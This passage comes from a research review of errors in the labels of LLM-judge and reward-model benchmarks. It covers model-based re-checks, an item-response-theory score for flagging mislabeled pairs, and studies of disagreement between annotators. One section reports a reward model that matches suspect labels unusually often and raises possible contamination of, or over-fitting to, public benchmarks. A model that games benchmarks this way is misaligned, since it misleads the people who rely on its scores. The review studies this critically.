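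The same explanation is less convincing for MiniCheck, which dropped from second to fifth among nine models, because its developers trained it on other data and it had less chance to learn these benchmarks' errors. A more likely cause is how Seo and colleagues chose which labels to re-check. They re-checked only those that four general-purpose models had disputed. They left those four out of the ranking, but o1 and the others probably dispute many of the same labels. Labels that only MiniCheck disputed were left unchanged.

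On the ambiguous items, o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels and MiniCheck scored 30.9, while random guessing would score around 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks handle ambiguous cases differently. But their selection method would produce low scores anyway, because a similar model had contradicted the label on every item they chose. Removing these items helps o1 more than MiniCheck because o1 had been marked wrong on nearly all of them. The new ranking may still be right, since o1 is a far more capable model, but this correction can't show that it is.

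TRUE has a similar problem. GPT-4 was part of the ensemble that chose which labels to re-check, and its score rose by ten points. GPT-4o, which wasn't in the ensemble, gained nine points, so the improvement isn't limited to the models that chose the labels. But GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4 and probably shares many of its mistakes. No one knows how much of the gain would remain if the undisputed labels were also re-checked.

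### Disputes that did not clear the judge

A re-check of mathematical proofs had nearly even results. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems that experts had marked from 0 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three models passed it. Its verdicts differed from the experts' on 121 proofs, passing 45 that the expert had failed and failing 76 that the expert had passed.

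Grayzel gave 40 of these proofs to GPT-5.5, a stronger model, without the expert's mark or the judges' scores. It sided with the expert on 22 and with the judges on 18:

| Disputed proofs | All | Re-graded | For the judges | For the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges pass, expert fails | 45 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Judges fail, expert passes | 76 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The expert's small lead depends on the makeup of the sample, which includes more than half of the first group of proofs but only a fifth of the second. Weighting the groups by their true sizes reduces the expert's share from 55% to about 52%. Even without this correction, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 69% because the sample has only 40 proofs.

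The re-grade therefore does not show that either side was right. Any mistakes that GPT-5.5 shares with the judges would tilt the result towards them, so it is more significant that they did not win a majority. Grayzel reports that GPT-5.5's decisions typically depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Instructions could settle such questions in advance.

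Many of the 45 false passes came from the grading scale. The expert gave 32 of those proofs a 4 or 5, but the judges' instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 and 7. A judge that also thought a proof deserved a 4 had to choose between 1 and 6, and the nearer option, 6, is a pass. The judge would then be marked wrong even though it agreed with the expert about the proof. GPT-5.5 had the same instructions, so it couldn't correct the problem.

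Letting judges use all eight marks would remove this source of error. If the results are corrected by dropping proofs instead, a fair correction would drop every proof an expert marked 4 or 5, including those the judges rightly failed. Dropping only the 32 proofs would be unfair, because it would remove only the judges' mistakes. Comparing proofs in pairs avoids the problem, as long as the judge picks the better proof directly instead of scoring each one on a coarse scale.

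### Unclear instructions and split verdicts

Instructions also caused disputes in a test of citations. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Six judges checked 624 claims against their cited sources, deciding whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They all agreed on 870 of the 1,248 decisions. A human reviewer confirmed those 870 and settled the other 378, of which 263 were about relevance and 115 about factual support.

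On the disputed decisions, individual judges agreed with the reviewer 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on support. These rates are low partly because they cover only decisions on which the judges disagreed, so some judges had to be wrong each time. A single judge dissented in 44% of the disputes, and the judges split evenly in 12%. Even if the reviewer had always sided with the majority whenever there was one, the average judge would have agreed with the reviewer only about 72% of the time.

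On factual support, though, the best judge reached only 67%. If the splits there resemble the overall ones, the reviewer must have sided with the minority fairly often, and a majority vote among the six models would have been a poor replacement for the reviewer. The reviewer also worked from the judges' decisions, which would tend to increase agreement with them. Because one person settled every dispute, nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

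The relevance disputes are weaker evidence about the judges, because Leung and colleagues traced many of them to a flaw in the instructions. The relevance question is whether the source provides supporting information for the claim, which overlaps with the separate question about factual support. For example, one planted error calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The intended answer is that the textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim. But a judge that calls the textbook irrelevant because it contradicts the claim has arguably followed the instructions.

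The same overlap may explain why judges seemed too strict about relevance in general. When Leung and colleagues later tested eight judges on the finished benchmark, the judges passed between 43% and 72% of sources as relevant, while the reviewer had passed 79%. A benchmark builder who saw only these scores might try to train a more lenient judge, but rewriting one line of the instructions would help more.

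### Failures sorted without checking the labels

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, treated the human labels as correct when they analysed judges' failures. They tested judges on 931 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on Android phones. Two to four annotators had watched each recording and marked the task as completed or not. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the annotators resolved disagreements by discussion.

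The team took five published judging methods and ran each with two underlying models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. For each model, they collected the recordings that at least four of the five methods got wrong and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the failure | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| *Judge rejects a completed task* | | |
| Relies on the last screen | 12 | 1 |
| Has a different idea of success | 9 | 4 |
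| Misses a change that no screen shows | 7 | 1 |
| Lacks visual confirmation of an action | 2 | 1 |
| *Judge accepts a failed task* | | |
| Trusts a screen that looks right | 8 | 17 |
| Accepts an incomplete result | 5 | 27 |
| Ignores a condition in the task | 5 | 27 |
| **Total** | **48** | **78** |

The people who sorted the failures were given the human label as the correct answer, and they chose from a fixed list of seven causes that didn't include a wrong label. In a check on 30 cases, two raters chose the same cause for 29. This shows that the categories are clear, but it doesn't test the labels, because both raters started from the same ones.

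Some of the examples look more like ambiguous items than judge errors. One task is "Start chatting in message." The agent opened a new conversation and stopped, which is labeled a success. The judges required it to send a message, which is also a reasonable reading of the task. In another example, the agent had to switch a profile to private. This is also labeled a success, but no screen shows that the switch worked, so a judge could defensibly withhold credit.

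A program can partly check the labels for tasks from AndroidWorld, one of the benchmark's six sources, by inspecting the state of the phone to determine whether the agent succeeded. The program matched the human labels on 94.6% of the AndroidWorld recordings. On the rest, either the program or the annotators must be wrong. Wang and colleagues treat the human labels as correct when scoring the judges, but rely on the program when measuring how well agents perform after training.

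The best candidates for a re-check are the 22 recordings that appear in both columns of the table. The Qwen-based judges accepted 17 of the 18 failed tasks that the GPT-based judges accepted, and the GPT-based judges rejected 5 of the 7 completed tasks that the Qwen-based judges rejected. This overlap is surprising because GPT-5-mini was mostly too strict and Qwen mostly too lenient. Wang and colleagues describe the 22 as genuinely ambiguous but still count them as judge failures and assign each a cause. A blind re-check of all 22 would take only a few hours.

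## Finding suspect labels from the pattern of judge verdicts

Re-reading 20,000 pairs is impractical, so a team has to choose which to read first. The pairs that judges fail include hard pairs as well as mislabeled ones, and comparing stronger judges with weaker ones helps tell them apart. Stronger judges pick the response labeled better more often than weaker judges do on hard pairs, but less often on mislabeled pairs, because they are more likely to notice that the other response is better.

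In this made-up example, the figures are the chances that a judge picks the response labeled as better. An ability of 0 is average, and one unit is one standard deviation of ability among the judges.

| Judge's ability | Hard pair | Mislabeled pair | Ambiguous pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| 0 | 56% | 44% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 50% |

A coding pair from RM-Bench shows how this happens. The user wants a JavaScript function that returns two counts, one of even palindromes and one of odd ones. The chosen response ends with "return (evenCount, oddCount)", which looks right, but JavaScript discards the first value and returns only the second. The rejected response returns both. A strong judge detects this error, picks the rejected response and is marked wrong, while a weak judge that misses it picks at random and is sometimes marked right.

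Land and Bikel built a statistical test on this pattern. They used item response theory, a method test designers developed to estimate both people's ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers, and applied it to AI models instead of people. They ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three were multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and versions of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). To avoid counting near-copies twice, they left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's.

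### The four-parameter curve

For each item, a curve describes how the chance of matching the label changes with ability:

P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability, which is the same for every item.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is.
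- c is the floor, the chance that a very weak model matches the label.
- d is the ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label.

The hard pair in the table has a = 2, b = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The mislabeled pair has the same values except that d = 0, so its curve falls towards d, even though d is called the "ceiling". If d were fixed at 1, the curve couldn't fall, and the mislabeled pair would only look very difficult.

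### Estimating ability first

Models' ability is measured against the labels, then used to identify which labels look wrong. Land and Bikel handle this circularity by fitting the curves in two stages.

They first drop 137 items on which the models' most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. For each of the remaining 19,164 items, they calculate how strongly a model's agreement with the label correlates with its performance on the rest of the item's subset. In the first stage, they use only the 16,300 items with a correlation above 0.2, fix the floor at chance and the ceiling at 1, and estimate every model's ability. In the second stage, they hold those abilities fixed and fit all 19,164 items one at a time.

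The correlation filter removes 97% of the items that the method later flags, which keeps most wrong labels from lowering the strongest models' scores. Without the filter, precision among the top 200 items drops only from 95% to 92%, presumably because wrong labels are too rare to change the models' ranking much.

### Forcing the ceiling to 1 and to 0

Sorting items by their estimated ceiling has two problems. The estimates bunch at the extremes, with 12,357 above 0.999 and 151 below 0.001, so they don't rank the items within either group. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution. For example, one mislabeled item from RewardBench 2 got a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve fit its verdicts better.

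Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. Each time they compute the likelihood, the probability that the fitted curve gives to the verdicts the models actually returned. The score is

Score = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

where the average runs over models. A positive score means that a falling curve fits better, and the item is flagged.

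Suppose the four judges in the table all judge the same pair, and the two weaker ones match its label while the two stronger ones don't. The probability of this result is 0.49 × 0.44 × 0.75 × 0.94, or about 15%, under the falling curve and 0.51 × 0.56 × 0.25 × 0.06, or about 0.4%, under the rising curve. The verdicts are therefore 36 times as likely under the falling curve, which gives a score of about 0.9. Real scores are lower because the method adjusts a, b and c separately for each ceiling, which can flatten a rising curve so that it fits falling data less badly. The JavaScript pair, for example, scored 0.385.

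A small score can be strong evidence when there are many models. If the 114 models were independent, a score of 0.05 would mean odds of about 300 to 1 for the falling curve over the rising one. But the models share training data and make many of the same mistakes. If they provided only as much evidence as 30 independent models, the odds would be between 4 and 5 to 1.

### How well the flags did

The method flagged 874 items, or 4.6% of those fitted. To check how many were flagged correctly, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, classify each item's label as correct, mislabeled or subjective (roughly, ambiguous). It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

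They also compared the score with simpler ways of ranking the same items. The first two columns of figures exclude subjective items, so 95% there means 190 mislabeled items for every 10 correctly labeled ones.

| Ranking method | Mislabeled, top 100 | Mislabeled, top 200 | Mislabeled or subjective, top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling score | 98% | 95% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement among the ten best models | 89% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
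| Low correlation with ability | 98% | 88% | 67.2% |
| Low estimated ceiling | 95% | 87% | 73.8% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

The forced-ceiling score does slightly better than counting how many of the ten best models reject the label. It finds seven more mislabeled items in the top 200 and about 21 more contestable labels over the whole list of 874. A benchmark builder who can't fit the curves would lose little by using the count.

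The gap also depends on a large panel. The score's precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models, but fell to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven, counting disagreements did slightly better (75%).

The lack of a flag from this method is weaker evidence about a label than a flag is. If 3% of the unflagged items have contestable labels, the method caught about 710 such labels and missed about 550, or over 40% of the contestable labels that GPT-5.4 could identify.

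### Rates by benchmark

The rates below follow from the counts in Land and Bikel's appendix:

| Benchmark | Items fitted | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 6 | 3.6% |
| GSM8K, multiple choice | 1,296 | 5 | 0.4% |
| MATH, multiple choice | 4,861 | 21 | 0.4% |

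These flag rates are more useful for finding the weak parts of a benchmark than for estimating how many labels are wrong, because some flags are false alarms and many bad labels go unflagged. In the chat section of RM-Bench at its hardest setting, 32% of items were flagged, compared with 21% of RewardBench 2's items on precise instructions, 14% of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, and under 1% of RewardBench's reasoning section.

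RM-Bench supplies 68% of the flags, so the overall precision figures mostly reflect that benchmark. Because RM-Bench repeats each source pair in several styles, a single mistake can produce several flags.

Many of the flagged JudgeBench pairs seem ambiguous, as the human re-check of the benchmark's disputed labels would suggest. In one pair, the question is how a virus most commonly kills a cell. The chosen response says that the virus triggers the cell's self-destruction, and the rejected one says that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies. Land and Bikel consider both answers defensible.

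The low rate for GSM8K is doubtful because an earlier manual revision marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions (about 9%) as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Part of the difference must come from the multiple-choice format, since a model that sees four options can often guess which one the author meant even when the question is badly worded. Similarly, a judge would often pick the intended response to a badly worded prompt if the rejected response were plainly bad.

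### Items that every model fails

The test can't score an item that all models fail, because strong and weak models then give the same result. Land and Bikel had set aside 1,685 items because the answers were unanimous, and on 27 of these every generative model rejected the label. They read the 27 by hand and judged 22 to be mislabeled, five to be subjective, and none to be correctly labeled but hard.

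That result depends on the standard used to decide which response is better. Fifteen of the 27 pairs come from the hardest chat setting of RM-Bench, which pairs a terse response with a long, formatted one containing an error. In one pair, the user asks for Java code that checks whether a number is a power of three. The chosen response describes a trick in one sentence and gives no code. The rejected response is a working program whose explanation misstates an exponent. Liu and colleagues designed such pairs to catch judges that prefer style to substance, but here the rejected response supplies the program the user asked for, so the judges' preference is easier to defend than the label.

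The instructions also pushed the models in the same direction, telling them to prioritise "instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail, and harmlessness". A judge told to consider only factual errors might have agreed with some of these labels. When nearly every strong model rejects a label, the label may be wrong, or the benchmark and the judging prompt may use different criteria.

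Every generative model's verdict matched the label on the other 1,658 unanimous items, so we can't use the verdicts to find any wrong labels among them.

### Who checked the flags

The biggest weakness of the 95% figure is that it comes from a model. GPT-5.4 judged each item after seeing up to three strong models' arguments for the label and up to three for the leading alternative. The score flags items on which strong models reject the label, and the check uses another strong model to judge whether they were right.

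This check can't detect mistakes that strong models share. If they all reject a correct label, the item is flagged, GPT-5.4 probably rejects the label too, and the false alarm counts as a success. If they all accept a wrong label, the item isn't flagged, and GPT-5.4 is unlikely to reject the label either. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it left the ranking almost unchanged, which rules out a direct influence on the scores, but the other 113 models could still share a bias with it.

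Land and Bikel themselves read every item outside GPQA that scored above 0.05, 522 items by the counts in their appendix. They report that GPT-5.4 detected many failures accurately but sometimes upheld a label where "subjective" would have been fairer. In one case it accepted a label because it relied on other models' miscounts of palindromes. Such mistakes would make the published precision too low, while shared errors would make it too high. The paper doesn't give a precision figure based on the human readings. It also doesn't say that the readers were blind to the flags, which could have anchored their judgments if they weren't.

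### Older methods, and what people found when they checked

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their procedure guesses the true answers, calculates how often each observer disagrees with them, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. GLAD, the method Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, also accounts for each item's difficulty. On Land and Bikel's data, 81.5% of the 200 items GLAD ranked highest were mislabeled, a lower share than when items were ranked by the number of disagreements among the ten best models.

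Other methods train a model on the labels themselves. *Confident Learning* (2019) estimates how often items of each true class are given each label, and found errors in ImageNet, in the handwritten digits of MNIST and in Amazon reviews. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) tracked the probability that a model gave to each item's label during training. If the probability stayed low throughout, the label was suspect.

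To set a cutoff for suspect labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of sentence puzzles, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped ones. They did something similar with SNLI, where the classifier flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 items. Two of the researchers then re-labeled a mix of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the original labels or the classifier's predictions. On SNLI, 76% of the flagged items were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. On WinoGrande, the shares were 67% and 13%.

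This is good evidence that a model's difficulty with a label can indicate a real defect. A blind comparison of the same kind would settle most doubts about the forced-ceiling score. The older method is poorly suited to judge benchmarks because it requires training a model on the dataset, and a test set is often too small for that.

The most closely related work that includes a human check is *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). Truong, Tu and colleagues assume that a benchmark's average score measures one ability. If so, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too, and a question that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is suspect. The team flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks and had people review them, including two doctors for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam.

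The reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of the flagged questions in one benchmark, the highest rate among the nine. That figure includes grading errors that hardly arise with pairs, such as a program that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". This is still the best evidence that people often agree with flags based only on right and wrong answers. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which fits Land and Bikel's finding that precision holds up with 57 models and drops with 29.

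Weaker models can do better for reasons other than a wrong key, as one of the confirmed flaws shows. A safety test asks in thick slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to see whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Models that don't know the slang write about actual birds and score higher. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes another statistic of this type but doesn't try to distinguish a wrong key from an ambiguous question or one that measures a different skill, so a person has to do that.

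### Correct labels that look wrong

A correctly labeled pair can also produce a falling curve if it is too hard for every model in the panel. For example, a pair might contain one valid proof and one with a subtle gap. The weakest judges can't follow either proof, so they guess and match the label half the time. Stronger judges follow both but distrust an unusual but legitimate step in the valid proof, so they pick the flawed one. Only a judge better than any in the panel would see the gap. The full curve falls and then rises, but the panel covers only the falling part, which looks the same as the curve of a mislabeled pair.

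GPQA Diamond gives a rough idea of how often the method flags correct labels. Its builders kept a question only if two independent experts both answered it correctly, so Land and Bikel assume that all its answer keys are right. The method still flagged 6 of the 165 questions. On one about molecular symmetry, strong models agree on triisopropyl borate instead of the keyed compound. GPQA's wrong options are meant to fool people outside the field, and here they seem to fool strong models more than weak ones, which answer almost at random.

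The six false alarms are 3.6% of the questions (95% interval 1.7% to 7.7%). Across all seven benchmarks, the method flagged about 0.9% of the items whose labels were counted as correct, either by GPT-5.4 or under the GPQA assumption. So a correct label may be about four times as likely as usual to be flagged on very hard questions. This estimate is uncertain because some of the six answer keys may be contestable. One question asks which pitfalls in genomics are "the most common" sources of errors that are difficult to spot, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

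Better models should eventually make it possible to tell a hard pair from a mislabeled one, because the curve for the hard pair should start to rise while the curve for the mislabeled pair should stay low. Anyone who keeps the item-by-item results can add the new models and rerun the test.

The test also assumes that one number describes a model's ability on everything from chat to code. When Land and Bikel let ability vary by subset, reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on mathematics, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. If a panel's strongest models share a weak spot, correct labels in that area could therefore look wrong. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item also affects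 the predicted chance of success. This lets a generally strong model do badly on a group of items without changing the difficulty of those items for other models.

### The reward model that agrees with suspect labels

Researchers can also use the flagged items to examine a judge. Land and Bikel did this and found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of suspect preference labels, compared with 38% for its peers. On the multiple-choice tests, reward models as a group were not especially likely to agree with suspect labels.

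Land and Bikel suspect either contamination or over-fitting to public benchmarks. Contamination could have happened by accident. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the model's developers assembled 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them. Land and Bikel note that the pairs come from public datasets, which overlap with the sources of the benchmarks. The developers could also have over-fitted the model by choosing among versions based on benchmark scores or by generating training data that resembles the tests.

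About 500 items on the four preference benchmarks, or 3.9% of those fitted, scored above 0.05. Matching 78% of these labels instead of 38% adds about 1.6 points to the model's overall score. On RewardBench alone it would add about one point, which is large enough to matter because a model from the same family led GPT-6 there by 1.5 points.

A third explanation, more favourable to the model, is that it resists biases of style, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* claims its models do. About three-quarters of those 500 items come from RM-Bench, and a reward model trained to ignore length and formatting might pick RM-Bench's terse, error-free responses for the reason the benchmark's builders intended. Land and Bikel allow that a model may share a benchmark's labeling rule for reasons other than contamination, but they don't break the 78% down by benchmark. If the model matches suspect labels mainly where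 a terse response faces a long one with an error, resistance to style is a plausible cause. If it also matches them on buggy code such as the JavaScript function, contamination or over-fitting becomes much more likely.

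## When annotators disagree: mistakes and real differences of judgment

A single label can't show whether a pair is clear-cut or ambiguous, because it doesn't show what a second person would have chosen. Suppose each annotator errs on 20% of clear-cut pairs and is equally likely to pick either response on ambiguous ones. Three labels help a little, because the annotators will split two to one on 48% of the clear-cut pairs and 75% of the ambiguous ones. With ten labels, at least seven will agree on 88% of the clear-cut pairs and 34% of the ambiguous ones.

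A majority label doesn't show how many annotators disagreed. A 10–0 vote and a 6–4 vote produce the same gold label, and a judge that picks the other response loses the same point in both cases. Guo could find the disputed answers in VQA v2 only because the benchmark keeps all ten answers to each question.

Even a full vote count doesn't show why annotators disagreed. In a six-to-four split, the four may have missed an error, which makes the pair hard, or they may have wanted something different in a response than the other six did, which makes the pair ambiguous. To tell which, researchers need to know why the annotators chose as they did and whether they would stand by their choices.

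### Asking annotators to review their own labels

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats a label as an error if the people who gave it no longer defend it. Its 500 items come from MNLI, a benchmark that labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier annotators had disagreed about every item.

Three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's authors gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four annotators read all the reasons for each item, without names, and decided whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still approves their own reason.

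One item pairs a first sentence stating that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with a second stating that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "implies" and another chose "contradicts", but both later rejected their own reasons. The other two chose "neither" because the first sentence gives only the low end of the price, and they stood by that reason. "Neither" is therefore the only valid label under the team's definition. But two of the three annotators who hadn't chosen "contradicts" still accepted the reason given for it, so a vote among peers would have kept that label too.

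| | Labels on the 500 items | Labels per item | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Without labels that annotators withdrew | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Only labels that most peers accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 labels, or 15%. One label per item would have made 500, so the first round had 378 extra labels. Mistakes account for at most about a third of these. The rest are interpretations that at least one annotator still defended a month later.

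Annotators who review their own labels can miss errors, since someone who misunderstands the task may approve the same bad reason twice. The review can also count valid labels as errors, if an annotator gives up a defensible reading after seeing that three colleagues chose another. The rise in agreement to 0.69 is partly automatic, because the step that produces it removes the labels that peers reject. The rates are probably higher than in an ordinary dataset, since the team chose items that people had disagreed about.

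The study also shows how much the written reasons add to a vote count. The team ranked all 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors, using several methods, and checked the top 100 on each list:

| Ranking method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15% |
| Dataset Cartography (average probability during training) | 24% |
| Fewest votes among 100 crowdworkers | 35% |
| Fewest votes among the four annotators | 42% |
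| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 46% |
| Fewest approvals from peers, reading the reasons | 47% |

Three trained peers who read the annotators' reasons for their labels found more errors than a count of 100 crowdworkers' votes did. Part of this advantage comes from how an error is defined, because a label that several of the four annotators gave counts as an error only if everyone who gave it withdraws it. Dataset Cartography had done well at finding wrong labels in other datasets but did poorly here. Unlike GPT-4, it didn't have the annotators' reasons.

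*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to the same two rounds to separate each item's difficulty from stable differences between annotators.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried their procedure only on this task, but it should also work for test pairs. In the problem about the hawk's prey, an annotator who chose the answer with the shorter path would probably withdraw that choice after reading that even a straight line would be longer than that path. An annotator who prefers one environmental slogan to another has no such reason to change their mind.

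### Why people prefer different responses

Much of the disagreement about chatbot responses to everyday requests seems to be about style. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the team derived preferences for 12,000 pairs from the scores.

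They call preferences diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the authors then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to a pair:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
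| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model claims it can't do | 4% | 4% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and either could suit the user.

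Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes, but their method can't fully support this. Their list of ten causes doesn't include slips by annotators, such as misreading the prompt, so the team had no category for a suspected slip. They also inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators. Annotators may have disagreed about two responses of different lengths for some other reason, and pairs on which everyone agreed may differ in length just as often. The table is good evidence that annotators could reasonably prefer either response in many of the disputed pairs, but it doesn't show how many chose for those reasons.

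Judges and reward models mostly treat pairs that divide annotators like pairs with an agreed winner. Zhang and colleagues tested both datasets with a widely used judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner on 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed on one, 43% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie, and 74% of the pairs where annotators were divided. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between responses when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

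The team would like judges to call divided pairs ties. That is debatable when three of four annotators prefer the same response, because a judge asked which response most people prefer should pick that one. It is more worrying that the judge consistently took one side on certain disputes. On divided pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, it preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer would lose points for having its assistant refuse whenever some users would want it to, even though that policy is defensible.

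Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a spread of opinions for each response instead of a single number. Given a random pair that annotators disagreed on and a random pair they agreed on, these models identify the divided one 58 to 65% of the time. Picking by the gap between ordinary rewards works only 40 to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Even the new models are therefore better suited to choosing pairs for people to read than to deciding which pairs are ambiguous.

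### A committee of reward models

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) measured how often models disagreed with human labels, then asked people to explain the disagreements. They compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a popular dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with the choices of eight reward models that had done well on RewardBench. For 37% of the labels, all eight models agreed with the human choice. Four to seven agreed for another 37%, one to three for 19%, and none for 7%.

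Three annotators then re-labeled 40 pairs from each of these four groups. They could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained their choices. In one pair where no reward model agreed with the original label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys.

From the explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliable labels:

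| Source | Models and new annotators oppose the label | New annotators call both bad | New annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original labeler | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

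When all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with a label, the original labeler had usually made a mistake. When the new annotators disagreed with one another, 94% of the cases were due to subjective questions, criteria or thresholds. The samples are small (the first column covers at most 40 pairs), but the contrast is too large to depend on a few pairs.

The committee's judgments are not ground truth. Its members were chosen for their performance on RewardBench, which has some contestable labels, and they may make the same mistakes. They also cannot report that both responses are bad. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match people's preferences.

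They nevertheless cleaned the dataset automatically by reversing every label that no model in the committee agreed with. Their evidence doesn't justify this, because more than a third of the cases in the first column had some other cause, and reversing a label doesn't help if both responses are harmful. A model trained on the cleaned data predicted 83% of the labels in its test set, compared with 72% for a model trained and tested on the original data. If the committee also cleaned the test labels, part of the gain may have come from making those labels easier for models to predict.

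### When more than one rating is reasonable

Yeh and colleagues let their annotators say that both responses were good. Most annotators have to pick one, so a pair can be ambiguous even when a large majority picks the same response.

Suppose 80% of annotators find responses A and B both acceptable, 10% accept only A, and 10% accept only B. If everyone who accepts both picks A because it is longer, A wins 90% to 10%. The pair looks clear-cut, and a judge that picks B is marked wrong, although 90% of annotators find B acceptable. Collecting more votes would not help, because every new annotator faces the same forced choice.

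Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe this mathematically. For each item, they write the votes as

O = F(Eθ)

- θ gives the share of annotators who, when working carefully, would endorse each set of answers ("only A", "only B" or "both").
- E is a table of the chances that an annotator reports a different set by mistake.
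- F is a table of the chances that an annotator with a given set picks each answer when forced to choose one.
- O gives the share of votes for each answer.

θ represents real differences of judgment, E represents mistakes, and F represents the effect of the forced choice. Many combinations of the three produce the same votes, so the votes alone don't determine θ. The remedy is to ask at least some annotators for every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call these answers a response set. For simplicity, they assume that E and F are the same for all annotators, so their model doesn't cover cases where some annotators are more careless than others.

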